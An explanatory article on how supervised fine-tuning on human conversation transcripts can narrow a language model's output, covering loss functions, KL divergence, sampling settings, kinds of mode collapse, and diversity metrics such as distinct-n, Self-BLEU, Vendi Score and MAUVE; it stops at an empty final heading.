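# Supervised fine-tuning on human transcripts and the collapse toward repetitive output

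## Training a language model on human conversations

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each word that might come next in a text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training of an existing language model on examples that pair an input with the output the model should reproduce. When the examples come from transcripts of conversations, the model learns to answer as one of the recorded speakers did. Models trained this way can end up with a narrower range of behaviour than the people they imitate. They overuse the most common conversational behaviours, repeat themselves, and seldom produce the rarer ones.

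Researchers train on transcripts for several purposes. *TeachLM* (Perczel, Chow and Demszky, 2025) fine-tunes tutoring models on recorded one-to-one lessons, because ordinary chatbots lecture at length and give answers away, and months of rewriting their instructions had not fixed this. *A Multistage Fine-Tuning and Empathy Alignment Approach for an Emotional Support Dialogue* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses counselling sessions to build a Chinese support system meant to offer more than generic comfort. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) trains a user simulator, a model that plays the human user so that developers can test a chatbot against the vague and piecemeal requests real people make. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) first trains its debater models on transcripts of human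 and GPT-4 debates, as part of an experiment in supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check.

Some of these projects start from a base model, which has only been trained to predict general text. Most researchers start from an instruction-tuned model, which has had further training to act as an assistant. Naous and colleagues tried both and found that the base model ended up better at predicting what human users wrote. They guess that this is because assistant training relies on synthetic text that is very different from the way users write.

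Many assistants have also gone through preference training, which pushes a model toward outputs that people or a scoring model rate higher. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) describe the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. Annotators pick the better of two replies, and a reward model learns to score replies to match those choices. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model toward high scores, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

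### From a conversation to training examples

Recorded conversations need a lot of preparation before a model can train on them. Perczel and colleagues had over 100,000 hours of recorded tutoring. They transcribed the audio, assigned each utterance to tutor or student, and had another language model correct the grammar, delete interjections such as "gotcha" and "uh-huh", remove the tutors' personal anecdotes, and merge consecutive utterances so that the speakers strictly alternated. Wang and colleagues changed their transcripts more heavily. They dropped the 41 percent of counsellor turns on which two labelling models disagreed about what the counsellor was doing, then had a language model reword each of the remaining 104,897 turns to fit its label more clearly. Such editing removes some of the variety in the human speech before training starts. A fair human baseline therefore has to come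 from the edited transcripts, as it did when Perczel and colleagues evaluated their fine-tuned tutors.

The next step is to cut each conversation into examples, with the history as input and the next human turn as target. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change*, illustrate this with a three-round conversation about giving up smoking. In the first example, the input is the client's opening complaint of being under pressure and unable to stop smoking, and the target is the counsellor's first reply. In the second, the input is that exchange plus the client's next turn, and the target is the counsellor's second reply. The third adds another round. Hu and colleagues cut up their test dialogues this way after GPT-4 had rewritten them, and *ConvoLearn* (2026) does the same with training data for tutors. Some datasets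 add more to the input, such as *TACT* (2026), another tutoring project, where half of the examples include a note on what the student has just done.

To train a user simulator, Naous and colleagues took real chats between people and ChatGPT and used the person's turns, rather than the assistant's, as the targets. The opening turn has no history, so its input is a one-line summary of what the user wanted. A conversation with K user turns gives K + 1 examples, because an extra example at the end teaches the model to emit a special symbol meaning that the user has left. The 343,951 conversations produced 1,047,930 examples. In all these formats, the history comes from the recorded conversation, so during training the model never has to continue from its own earlier turns.

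### The cross-entropy loss

Models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the history and the tokens before it. The cross-entropy loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens people produced. Suppose a tutor's recorded reply has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8. Their negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.61 and 0.22, and the average is 0.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Many papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to this average, here 2.3. A token adds nothing to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 1, and a great deal if the probability is close to 0. Wang and colleagues write the loss with a mask, a multiplier of 1 for every token of the counsellor's reply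 and 0 for everything before it, so that the model uses the history to predict the reply but the history does not count toward the loss. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss, using a small batch of examples at a time.

The effect on variety is easier to see with conversational moves than with words. A move is what a turn or sentence does, such as asking, advising or praising. Suppose that at one point in a lesson, human tutors ask a question 40 percent of the time, give a hint 30 percent, praise the student 20 percent and make a joke 10 percent. In this example, each turn is one move and each move is one token, though real turns often combine moves, and *Exploring LLMs for Predicting Tutor Strategy and Student Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) allows one or more per tutor turn.

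A model with exactly the human probabilities has an expected loss of

0.4 × 0.92 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 1.28 nats,

where the second number in each product is the negative logarithm of the model's probability for that move. Now take a model that has collapsed toward questions, with probabilities of 70, 20, 8 and 2 percent. Its expected loss is

0.4 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 1.61 + 0.2 × 2.53 + 0.1 × 3.91 = 1.52 nats.

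The collapsed model scores better when the human tutor asks a question, but it scores worse the other 60 percent of the time, and its overall score is worse. No set of probabilities gives an average loss below 1.28. Aboulalaâ (2026) explains in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that the logarithmic loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probabilities. Counting correct guesses would not reward a model for matching the human proportions, because a model that always guessed "question" would be right 40 percent of the time, while one that guessed in human proportions would be right only 30 percent of the time.

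Each example treats one recorded reply as the only right answer, so on its own it pulls the model toward certainty. Over many examples, these pulls balance if the model already matches the human mixture. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, follow a single training step using the same four probabilities. If the recorded reply is the third option, the step raises that option's score in proportion to 0.8 and lowers the other three in proportion to their current probabilities, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. Praise appears in 20 percent of the tutor's examples, gaining 0.8 in each of those and losing 0.2 in each of the others, so the net push is zero. In the collapsed model, jokes gain 0.98 in a tenth of the examples and lose 0.02 in the rest, so the net push is upward. In expectation, SFT therefore moves a collapsed tutor back toward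 the human mixture.

### Drawing a reply

A trained model produces a reply by sampling one token at a time from the probabilities it has learned. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at a line one unit long. The line is divided into pieces, one for each possible next token, and each piece is as long as that token's probability. The token the dart hits is added to the reply, then the model computes new probabilities for the next token, and the process repeats until the reply ends. Plain sampling reproduces the trained probabilities exactly, so if tutors joke in 10 percent of their turns in the training transcripts, a perfectly trained model would do the same.

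Most systems adjust the probabilities before sampling a token. One setting, temperature (T), raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, while a lower one shifts probability from rare tokens to likely ones. Near zero, the system almost always picks the likeliest token. At T = 0.5, the perfect tutor's mixture of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent becomes 53, 30, 13 and 3. Another common setting, top-p, keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold, typically 0.9 to 0.95. At 0.9, the tutor's jokes disappear because the other three moves already make up 90 percent.

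These settings reduce the chance of sampling an implausible token. Aboulalaâ calculates that if such tokens together hold 3 percent of the probability at each step, a 500-token reply will almost certainly contain at least one, and everything after it builds on the mistake. But the settings themselves also narrow the output. An experimenter who wants to measure how training changed the variety of a model's output has to sample at temperature 1 without truncation, or else treat the human baseline's wider spread with some caution.

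### Two directions of divergence

The gap between the two expected losses above, 1.52 − 1.28 = 0.24, is a quantity with a name. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and its value depends on which of them comes first:

forward KL = Σ human(x) × log [human(x) / model(x)]

reverse KL = Σ model(x) × log [model(x) / human(x)]

Both sums run over all possible replies x, and both are zero when the model matches the humans exactly and positive otherwise. Zeng and colleagues show that minimising the SFT loss is the same as minimising the forward KL, because the two differ only by the unpredictability of the human replies (1.28 nats in the example), which training cannot change. The KL is forward because transcripts contain replies that people gave, so the average runs over human replies, weighted by how often people gave them. The reverse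 KL averages over the model's replies instead, so computing it requires fresh output from the model and an estimate of how likely a human would have been to say the same thing, neither of which is in the transcripts.

The two directions tolerate different mistakes, as the tutor example brings out.

| Model's probabilities in percent (question / hint / praise / joke) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
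| 40 / 30 / 20 / 10, the human mixture | 0 | 0 |
| 70 / 20 / 8 / 2 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 44 / 33 / 22 / 0, never jokes | infinite | 0.11 |
| 100 / 0 / 0 / 0, only asks | infinite | 0.92 |
| 36 / 27 / 18 / 9, and 10 for a move no tutor makes | 0.11 | infinite |

*Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) proves that forward KL goes to infinity as the model's probability for any group of replies found in the human data goes to zero. The divergence grows slowly, though. If human tutors joked 10 percent of the time, a model that joked 5 percent of the time, with its other moves scaled up to match, would have a forward KL of only 0.02 nats.

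Once the model stops joking, the joke term drops out of the reverse KL, leaving only a mild penalty for making the other moves a little too often. Even a complete collapse is penalised. A tutor that only asks questions has a reverse KL of 0.92 nats, and the human mixture is still the optimum. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on image generators whose mathematics carries over, therefore overstates the case when it concludes that reverse KL lets a model collapse onto a single kind of output "without penalty". The choice of KL affects how a model errs when it cannot match the humans exactly. Under reverse KL, it tends to do a few human things and leave out the rest (mode-seeking behaviour). Under forward KL, it spreads over everything people do (mode-covering), and *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) warns that a model of limited capacity may spread too widely.

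An experiment in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) changed only the direction of the KL divergence. A small model learning news facts from a teacher model reached 38 percent accuracy with forward KL and 11 percent with reverse KL. On a tool-use task that it could already partly do, the gap was smaller, 66 percent against 56. This fits the formula, since reverse KL averages over the model's own output and so gives little weight to things the model hardly ever produces. The experiment did not measure variety. Preference training also uses reverse KL. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* shows that reward training with a KL penalty amounts to minimising the reverse KL to the starting model's distribution reweighted toward high-scoring replies.

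On this account, SFT should not cause a collapse in variety. Its loss is lowest when the model reproduces the human mixture of replies, and a model that falls short of that should err toward too much variety. Yet Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested models from several families and found that the range of their output narrowed after SFT. Li and colleagues report the same. Both groups trained on instructions paired with model answers, not on transcripts of human conversations, so their results do not settle what happens with conversations. But they used the same cross-entropy loss, and the argument from forward KL applies to instructions too. That argument assumes unlimited human replies, a model flexible enough to match them, training that reaches the exact minimum, and sampling that does not alter the probabilities.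 Real projects meet none of these conditions fully, but it is not obvious why the result is so often too little variety when the loss favors errors toward too much.

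## What mode collapse means, and what it does not

In statistics, a mode is a peak in a distribution, which here means a common kind of reply. Mode collapse occurs when a model's outputs concentrate on fewer kinds of reply than appear in the human transcripts it was trained on. A model can be narrower than people in several ways, and the overall frequency of each conversational move reveals only some of them.

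Take again the tutors who ask a question in 40 percent of their turns, give a hint in 30, praise in 20 and joke in 10. Model A draws every turn independently at those rates. Model B draws one move at the start of each conversation, at the same rates, and repeats it until the end. Over many conversations, both models have exactly the human frequencies. But in Model A, the chance that two consecutive turns match is

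0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30,

while in Model B they always match. Four students in ten get a tutor that only asks questions, and one in ten gets a tutor that only jokes. The training loss would catch this, because Model B gives zero probability to every change of move that a human tutor makes. A tally of moves over the whole corpus would miss it.

### Four kinds of narrowing

Model B's fault is repetition within one conversation. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) measured this in emotional-support conversations. Its measure, stickiness, is the probability that a move used in one turn appears again in the same speaker's next turn. Stickiness was between 0.50 and 0.56 for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and 0.27 for human supporters in a separate set of conversations. Part of the gap arises because the models gave advice in 64 to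 89 percent of their turns, and a move that common will often recur by chance. But using a move also raised the chance of using it again much more for the models than for the people.

Rerunning Model B's fifth turn from the same history produces the same move every time. But a model can repeat itself without losing this variety at each turn. Suppose human tutors who have just asked a question give a hint half the time and praise the other half. A model that gives a hint half the time and asks another question the other half varies its next move just as much as the tutors do, but it repeats itself whenever it asks another question.

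Sameness across several replies to the same context is a separate fault, and it can't be detected from a single conversation. A hypothetical Model C works through a fixed cycle of ten moves: question, hint, question, praise, question, hint, question, praise, hint, joke. It starts the cycle at a different place for each lesson topic. Model C uses each move as often as humans do, never repeats a move twice in a row, and responds differently to different lessons, but at any given point in a given lesson it has only one possible reply.

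Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, separate this kind of variety from variety across contexts. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 Reddit posts at temperature 1 and, for any measure of diversity D, calculated

per-input diversity = average over posts of D(the 16 summaries of that post)

across-input diversity = D(one summary from each of the 500 posts).

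In a summarization experiment, a model trained with RLHF had much lower per-input diversity in wording and meaning than the SFT model it started from, but only slightly lower across-input diversity. It wrote nearly the same summary each time it was given the same post, but still wrote different summaries for different posts. This narrowing is hard to compare with human variation because a transcript normally records only one human reply to each context.

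A model can also behave too similarly toward different speakers or in different situations. Suppose half the students are confident and half are hesitant, and human tutors adapt to them. The tutors' mix of questions, hints, praise and jokes is 60/30/5/5 with confident students and 20/30/35/15 with hesitant ones. Their overall mix is still 40/30/20/10, and Model A matches it perfectly by using that mix with everyone. Model A even repeats itself less than these tutors, whose consecutive turns match 36.5 percent of the time on average. But it no longer treats confident and hesitant students differently.

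Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, where they fine-tuned Llama models on the students' side of online maths lessons. The fine-tuned models' overall mix of moves was much closer to that of real students than the prompted models' mix was. But some real students were terse, some talkative and some persistently helpless, while the simulated ones responded in much the same way throughout. They observed this uniformity by reading the outputs and did not measure it.

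*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) measures a case of this, although in ordinary chatbots rather than models trained on transcripts. In replies to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support, GPT-4 Turbo averaged 5.50 different moves per reply and human writers averaged 5.49. Yet one sequence (paraphrase and validate the person's feelings, then give advice or information) fitted 88 to 92 percent of the models' replies and 61 percent of the human ones. The comparison somewhat favours the human writers, because Gueorguieva and colleagues looked for sequences that fitted as many of these same replies as possible. In a fresh sample, their templates fitted 60 to 83 percent of model replies.

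Finally, a model can leave out rare behaviour. If every joke in Model A were replaced with a reminder about homework, which no human tutor in this example gives, the model would still have four moves at 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, and consecutive turns would still match 30 percent of the time. Only a comparison with what human tutors do would show that the jokes were missing. In Gueorguieva and colleagues' study, 17.2 percent of human replies disclosed something about the writer's own life, and no model reply did. Even so, the models' ranking of moves from most to least common correlated with the human ranking at 0.94 or higher. Real students sometimes make typos or use excessive punctuation, but Scarlatos and colleagues' fine-tuned students rarely did.

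### Related terms

The term "mode collapse" comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator learns to tell those images from real ones. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) defines mode collapse as the generator turning many different random inputs into the same output. Complete collapse is rare, but partial collapse is common. For example, a generator may produce many views of the same dog. *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) emphasizes that the generator covers a few modes and misses others that are present throughout the training data.

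In a GAN, the generator may jump from one mode to another as the discriminator learns to reject each in turn. SFT has no discriminator, but GAN research is still relevant to why SFT narrows output. According to the tutorial, GANs collapse even when they minimise an approximation of forward KL, so a training objective that heavily penalises missing modes does not guarantee that training will find them.

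The term is used more loosely for language models. People applied it to OpenAI's models in 2022 and disagreed about why their output had narrowed. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), a study of repetitive AI-written stories, defines mode collapse as overfitting to a small set of samples during training. Under that definition, a model whose output narrowed for some other reason would not have mode collapse.

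Mode collapse is different from "model collapse", which usually refers to what happens when models train on the output of earlier models. In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a small model on human text, then used it to write a new training set of the same size for a fresh copy of the original model. They continued this for six generations, and the output became less varied with each one. Training on human transcripts corresponds only to the first generation, so errors that accumulate over generations can't explain any narrowing it causes. Some datasets fall in between, such as Wang and colleagues' counselling data, in which a language model had reworded the human turns before training.

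Researchers also define model collapse inconsistently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers, including lost modes, lost rare cases and shrinking variance, but also rising error on real data. In one case, two groups disagreed about an image model whose error doubled over five generations and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen, while the other disagreed because the error had stopped rising.

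People sometimes use "mode collapse" to describe looping as well. *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* (Du and Tanaka-Ishii, 2026) uses the term for everything from explicit loops to a gradual loss of diversity within a single generated text. A model that gets stuck on one sentence in one conversation has failed, but that conversation is little evidence about its range, because the model might get stuck on a different sentence every time or almost never get stuck. Model C never loops, yet it has no variety at any given point. Loops are evidence of mode collapse when they are more common across many conversations than among people.

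Some narrowing is intended. A base model can write recipes and legal contracts, but tutoring requires neither. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an overview page, reserves the term for losses that go beyond the intended assistant role. For models trained on transcripts, the way researchers prepared the data often shows what they intended. Perczel and colleagues deleted tutors' personal anecdotes from their transcripts, so a model that tells no anecdotes is behaving as they wanted. The chatbots' lack of self-disclosure may also be deliberate, since a model that described its own past experiences would be making them up.

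### Hard cases

A model trained on calls from call centre agents who read from a script should sound formulaic. It has collapsed only if it departs from the script less often, or in fewer ways, than the agents did. Real data can also be concentrated in one category. Experienced maths teachers and tutors who labelled student turns for Scarlatos and colleagues put 71 to 83 percent of them under answering a maths question. A simulated student that answers in 80 percent of its turns is therefore a faithful imitation, while one that answers in every turn has lost everything else that students do.

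A model can collapse even when its training data is formulaic. In *DIAL*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a user simulator on MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues in which crowd workers on both sides followed set tasks. Distinct two-word sequences, as a share of all two-word sequences, were less than half as common in the simulator's output as in the human text.

A counsellor may repeat a move on purpose. Paraphrasing the client shows that the counsellor has understood, and 91 percent of the human replies in Gueorguieva and colleagues' first study contained a paraphrase. A counsellor who paraphrases in every turn has a stickiness of 1 for that move, and a model that does the same is imitating correctly. The content of the paraphrase should still change as the client says new things, so a model could match the counsellor's moves and still repeat its own words. A model with a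 stickiness of zero would also be imitating incorrectly, since human supporters reused about a quarter of their moves in the next turn.

A model can also be more varied than people. In the previous section's table, one model used 10 percent of its turns for a move that no tutor makes and divided the rest in human proportions. The entropy of its moves, a measure of how unpredictable they are, is 1.48 nats, compared with 1.28 for the human tutors. This model imitates tutors badly, but it has not collapsed, because it still makes every move that the tutors make.

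Zhu and colleagues prompted five language models to play users of a mental-health chatbot. All five had higher word entropy than the real users, at 7.02 to 7.73 against 6.53. But none scored above 0.16 on MAUVE, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely a set of generated texts matches a set of human texts as a whole. Simulators fine-tuned on real users' messages scored above 0.9. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* counts diversity only among outputs that meet a quality threshold. This excludes nonsense, but a sensible reply that no real user would write still counts.

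### The choice of reference point

Whether a model has collapsed depends on what it is compared with, and different comparisons can give opposite answers. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on increasing numbers of real conversations with the mental-health chatbot. One of their measures was distinct-2 (D-2), the number of different two-word sequences in a conversation divided by the total number of two-word sequences.

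| Who writes the user's turns | D-2 |
|---|---|
| Real users | 0.872 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted to play a user | 0.651 |
| Fine-tuned on 10,000 conversations | 0.756 |
| Fine-tuned on 40,000 conversations | 0.782 |
| Fine-tuned on 160,000 conversations | 0.728 |

The simulator trained on 160,000 conversations is less varied than real users. It is more varied than the prompted model it started from, so by that standard fine-tuning widened its range. But it is less varied than the simulator trained on 40,000 conversations, and this is the drop that Zhu and colleagues call mode collapse. All three statements are true. (D-2 tends to fall as texts get longer, so differences in message length may account for some of the gaps.)

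The right comparison for a fine-tuned model depends on the question. Comparing it with human transcripts shows whether it imitates its source, and comparing it with a prompted model shows whether fine-tuning was worth the effort. Comparing it with an earlier stage of the same model shows what a particular training step did. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* uses this approach to measure how each step changes diversity. Comparing it with a base model shows how much of the original range of output has survived, though some loss is usually intended.

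Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on human answers to a wide range of questions, then measured the perplexity of the new model's answers under the original model, where higher perplexity means less predictable text. The average was 2.68, compared with 1.30 for the original model's own answers and 1.26 after fine-tuning on answers that the original had written. Training on human text had made the model's answers much less typical of the original model. But the human answers in the dataset had a median perplexity of 7.04, so the fine-tuned model's answers were still predictable compared with people's. High perplexity also shows only that answers differ from the original model's, so a model that repeated one new pattern could score high too.

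A weak baseline can make an effect look larger than it is. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests, both within one model and across different ones. It counts two answers as convergent if their similarity score is above 0.8. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that the 2025 paper's baseline was pairs of answers to different requests, which have no topic in common and almost never reach 0.8. Among pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, they found that 20 to 32 percent passed the threshold. The original figure for all pairs answering the same request was 61 percent, so an effect remains, but it is only two to three times this new baseline.

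No one has established how similar human answers to those requests would be. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of the replies compared it to a river. People have been making that comparison since Heraclitus, so the models may have collapsed onto it or may be copying human habits accurately. A small trial with crowd workers did not settle the question, because the researchers suspected most submissions came from language models.

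A human baseline depends on which humans are chosen. The 17.2 percent rate of self-disclosure in Gueorguieva and colleagues' study came from hired writers with a background in psychology. In their second study, 68.2 percent of highly rated replies from Reddit users included self-disclosure. The two groups' use of moves correlated at only 0.37, while older and newer versions of the same model families correlated at 0.85 or more. For a model trained on transcripts, the natural baseline is conversations from the same source that were kept out of training. If a model trained on the Reddit replies disclosed something personal in only 17 percent of its own replies, it would have lost three-quarters of the Reddit users' self-disclosure, even though it matched the hired writers.

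## Measuring variety of wording and resemblance to human text

Once an experimenter has chosen a human baseline, the easiest way to compare a model with it is to count words. Suppose a tutor says three things in a short lesson on fractions: "What should we do first?", "What should we do next?" and "Good, now add the tops together." These turns contain 16 words but only 12 different ones, because "what", "should", "we" and "do" each appear twice.

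The type-token ratio (TTR) is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, here 12/16 = 0.75. Distinct-n is the same ratio for sequences of n words. The tutor's turns contain 13 two-word sequences, 10 of them different, so distinct-2 (D-2) is 10/13 = 0.77. D-3 is 8/10 = 0.80. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) introduced distinct-n when conversation models tended to answer almost anything with "I don't know".

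Word entropy also takes account of how evenly a speaker uses the words. If p(w) is the share of all words that are the word w, then

H = −Σ p(w) × ln p(w) = 4 × (2/16) × 2.08 + 8 × (1/16) × 2.77 = 2.43 nats.

The most that 16 words could reach is 2.77 nats, when all of them are different.

Any of these measures can describe one conversation or a whole collection. Zhu and colleagues, in the *DIAL* study of user simulators, calculate them for each session and then average the results, which measures variety within a conversation. Pooling all the sessions first also captures repetition between them. If the tutor said the same three things in each of 100 lessons, the average D-2 would still be 0.77, but the pooled D-2 would be 10/1,300, or about 0.008.

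Self-BLEU compares texts with one another. BLEU is a score from machine translation that measures how many of a text's word sequences also appear in a set of reference texts. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, proposed scoring each generated text against all the others and averaging the results, so a higher score means less variety. In the tutor's first turn, 4 of the 5 words and 3 of the 4 two-word sequences appear in the other turns. With sequences of up to two words, its BLEU score is the geometric mean of these shares, √(0.8 × 0.75) = 0.77. The second turn also scores 0.77, the third shares nothing with the others and scores 0, and the average is 0.52. (BLEU usually goes up to four words, and it penalises texts that are shorter than their references.)

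Self-BLEU can compare the turns of one conversation, as here, one reply to each of many contexts, or several replies to the same context, as in *Intent Factored Generation* (2025). It has no single standard form. *Joint Generator-Ranker Learning for Natural Language Generation* (2022) averages over pairs of texts instead of scoring each text against all the others, which would give the tutor 0.26 instead of 0.52. The score also depends on the number of texts, because each additional reference is another chance to find a match. *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) uses 1,000 sentences and notes that the *Texygen* paper leaves this number unclear.

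*Texygen* compared six text generators trained on image captions. The model trained only with cross-entropy loss had a Self-BLEU of 0.58 for sequences of up to four words, the lowest and so the most varied of the six, while LeakGAN, a GAN, had 0.85. This agrees with the theory that cross-entropy loss favours covering everything in the data, but it does not show that the model's output was as varied as the human captions.

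### The effect of length

Suppose a speaker draws words at random from a vocabulary of 1,000 equally common words. The first 100 words will contain about 95 different ones, for a TTR of 0.95. The first 1,000 will contain about 632, for a TTR of 0.63. The ratio falls because the speaker has fewer unused words left as the sample grows, even though the way they choose words hasn't changed. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, note that psychologists ran into this problem in the 1940s when they used TTR to study children with communication disorders.

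Entropy tends to rise with text length, because a text of C words cannot have an entropy above ln C. A user simulator that writes longer messages than real users will therefore tend to have a higher entropy and a lower D-2, even if it chooses words in the same way. Prompted Llama showed both differences from real users in the *DIAL* study.

Liu and colleagues correct for length by dividing the number of different words, N, by the number one would expect if all V words in the vocabulary were equally likely:

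EAD = N / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C]).

The random speaker scores about 1 at both lengths. In a test on everyday dialogues, two systems had the same distinct-1, although one's replies averaged 9.9 words and the other's 8.7. The corrected score ranked the system with longer replies higher, as human raters did. But real speakers use some words more often than others, and on Twitter data even the corrected score fell as texts got longer.

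A cruder solution is to compare texts of equal length. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compared news articles with summaries of them by six models. On a score that adds up distinct-1 to distinct-4, the journalists' full articles, averaging 452 words, came out less varied than the summaries from any of the models, which averaged 55 to 133 words. After the researchers cut all the summaries to the same length, Self-BLEU and a compression test both showed less variety in the models' summaries than in the human ones. (The compression test measures how much a file shrinks under gzip, which stores repeated strings only once.)

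*SPA* (2026), which measures variety in rewritten articles, discards texts under 100 words and cuts the rest to 100 words. That rule would discard most turns in a conversation, so an experimenter would have to join each speaker's turns before cutting them. The cut would also remove the later turns, and with them any repetition that starts only after a while.

### Variety of meaning

"Where do we begin?" and "What should we do first?" mean nearly the same thing but look almost unrelated when compared by word counts. To compare meanings, researchers use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They most often measure variety as the average distance between pairs of these lists.

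This average levels off quickly as the number of kinds of reply grows. If a tutor has k equally common kinds, with a distance of 1 between different kinds and 0 within a kind, the average distance over a large sample is 1 − 1/k. Going from two kinds to four raises it from 0.5 to 0.75, but going from 10 to 20 only raises it from 0.90 to 0.95. The Vendi Score, which *The Vendi Score* (2022) describes as the effective number of dissimilar items in a sample, would double in both cases. To calculate it, one builds a table of the similarities between all n texts, divides every entry by n, finds the table's eigenvalues, and raises e to the power of their entropy. If the tutor's first two turns had a similarity of 0.9 and the third had a similarity of 0 to both, the eigenvalues would be 0.63, 0.33 and 0.03, and the score would be 2.2, meaning the three turns count as slightly more than two different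 ones.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 such measures on artificial data and on Wikipedia texts. They varied the number of categories, how evenly the texts were spread across them, and how different the categories were, one at a time. Several measures tracked these changes better than average distance did. The best overall was Graph Entropy, which is calculated on a network built from the embeddings.

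The result also depends on what the embedding model captures. In the news study, average similarity between texts, measured with embeddings from the language model BERT, ranged only from 0.67 to 0.70 across three kinds of human text and six models. An experimenter using only that score would have found no difference between people and models.

### MAUVE

All the measures so far describe a set of texts without measuring how closely they resemble human writing. *MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) compares the model's texts directly with human ones to detect two kinds of error, writing things people would not and failing to write things people would.

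The calculation starts with samples of human and model texts, 5,000 of each in most of the experiments. An embedding model, GPT-2 Large by default, turns each text into a list of numbers. A clustering algorithm then sorts all the texts together into groups of similar texts, with 500 groups by default. Counting how many texts of each kind fall into each group gives two histograms, P for the humans and Q for the model.

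The obvious next step would be to calculate the KL divergence between the histograms in both directions, but either can be infinite if one histogram has an empty group. MAUVE therefore compares each histogram with a mixture of the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q. Sweeping λ from 0 to 1 traces a curve through the points

(exp[−c × KL(Q‖R)], exp[−c × KL(P‖R)]),

where c is a scaling constant, normally 5. MAUVE is the area under this curve. It equals 1 when the histograms match and approaches 0 when they have nothing in common.

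Suppose the human tutors use the 40/30/20/10 mix of questions, hints, praise and jokes, and each move forms its own group. A model that never jokes but otherwise keeps the human proportions has a MAUVE of 0.92, while one that only asks questions has 0.17. With c set to 1 instead of 5, these scores rise to 0.995 and 0.85, so someone who didn't know the value of c could mistake a complete collapse for a good match.

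For this reason, Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, recommend using MAUVE to rank models and not reading much into the score itself. The number of groups and the sample size also affect the score. Small samples inflate it, so the paper advises using at least 1,000 texts from each side and repeating the calculation to see how much the score varies. It also advises using texts of at least 256 tokens, because differences between shorter texts may not show up.

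Conversational turns are usually much shorter than that. In *DIGITAL COACH*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) compared human software coaches with six prompted models that wrote one sentence at a time. Self-BLEU and the Vendi Score both showed more variety among the humans, and the models' MAUVE scores were between 0.017 and 0.118. All three measures indicate that the models did not talk like the coaches, but small differences between the models' MAUVE scores are unreliable with sentences this short. Scoring one half of the human conversations against the other half gives a useful reference point.

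*On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) examined what MAUVE's groups capture. Shuffling the words of human texts moved them far from the originals, but deleting every "a", "an" and "the" made almost no difference. By this measure, human text without articles was closer to intact human text than GPT-2 XL's output was. Groups formed on general web text also separated authors and topics poorly, so MAUVE could miss a model that writes fluently in the wrong person's style.

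MAUVE can also stop distinguishing between good models. In *Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning*, Rosmine (2026) fine-tuned models of three sizes on web pages, and all three could score 0.996 or higher. Yet when a judge model compared human and generated texts for the same prompt, it chose the largest model's text only about a quarter of the time, even at that model's best settings. Rosmine proposes a competing training method, but MAUVE also saturated for models trained that way.

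### Discriminator tests

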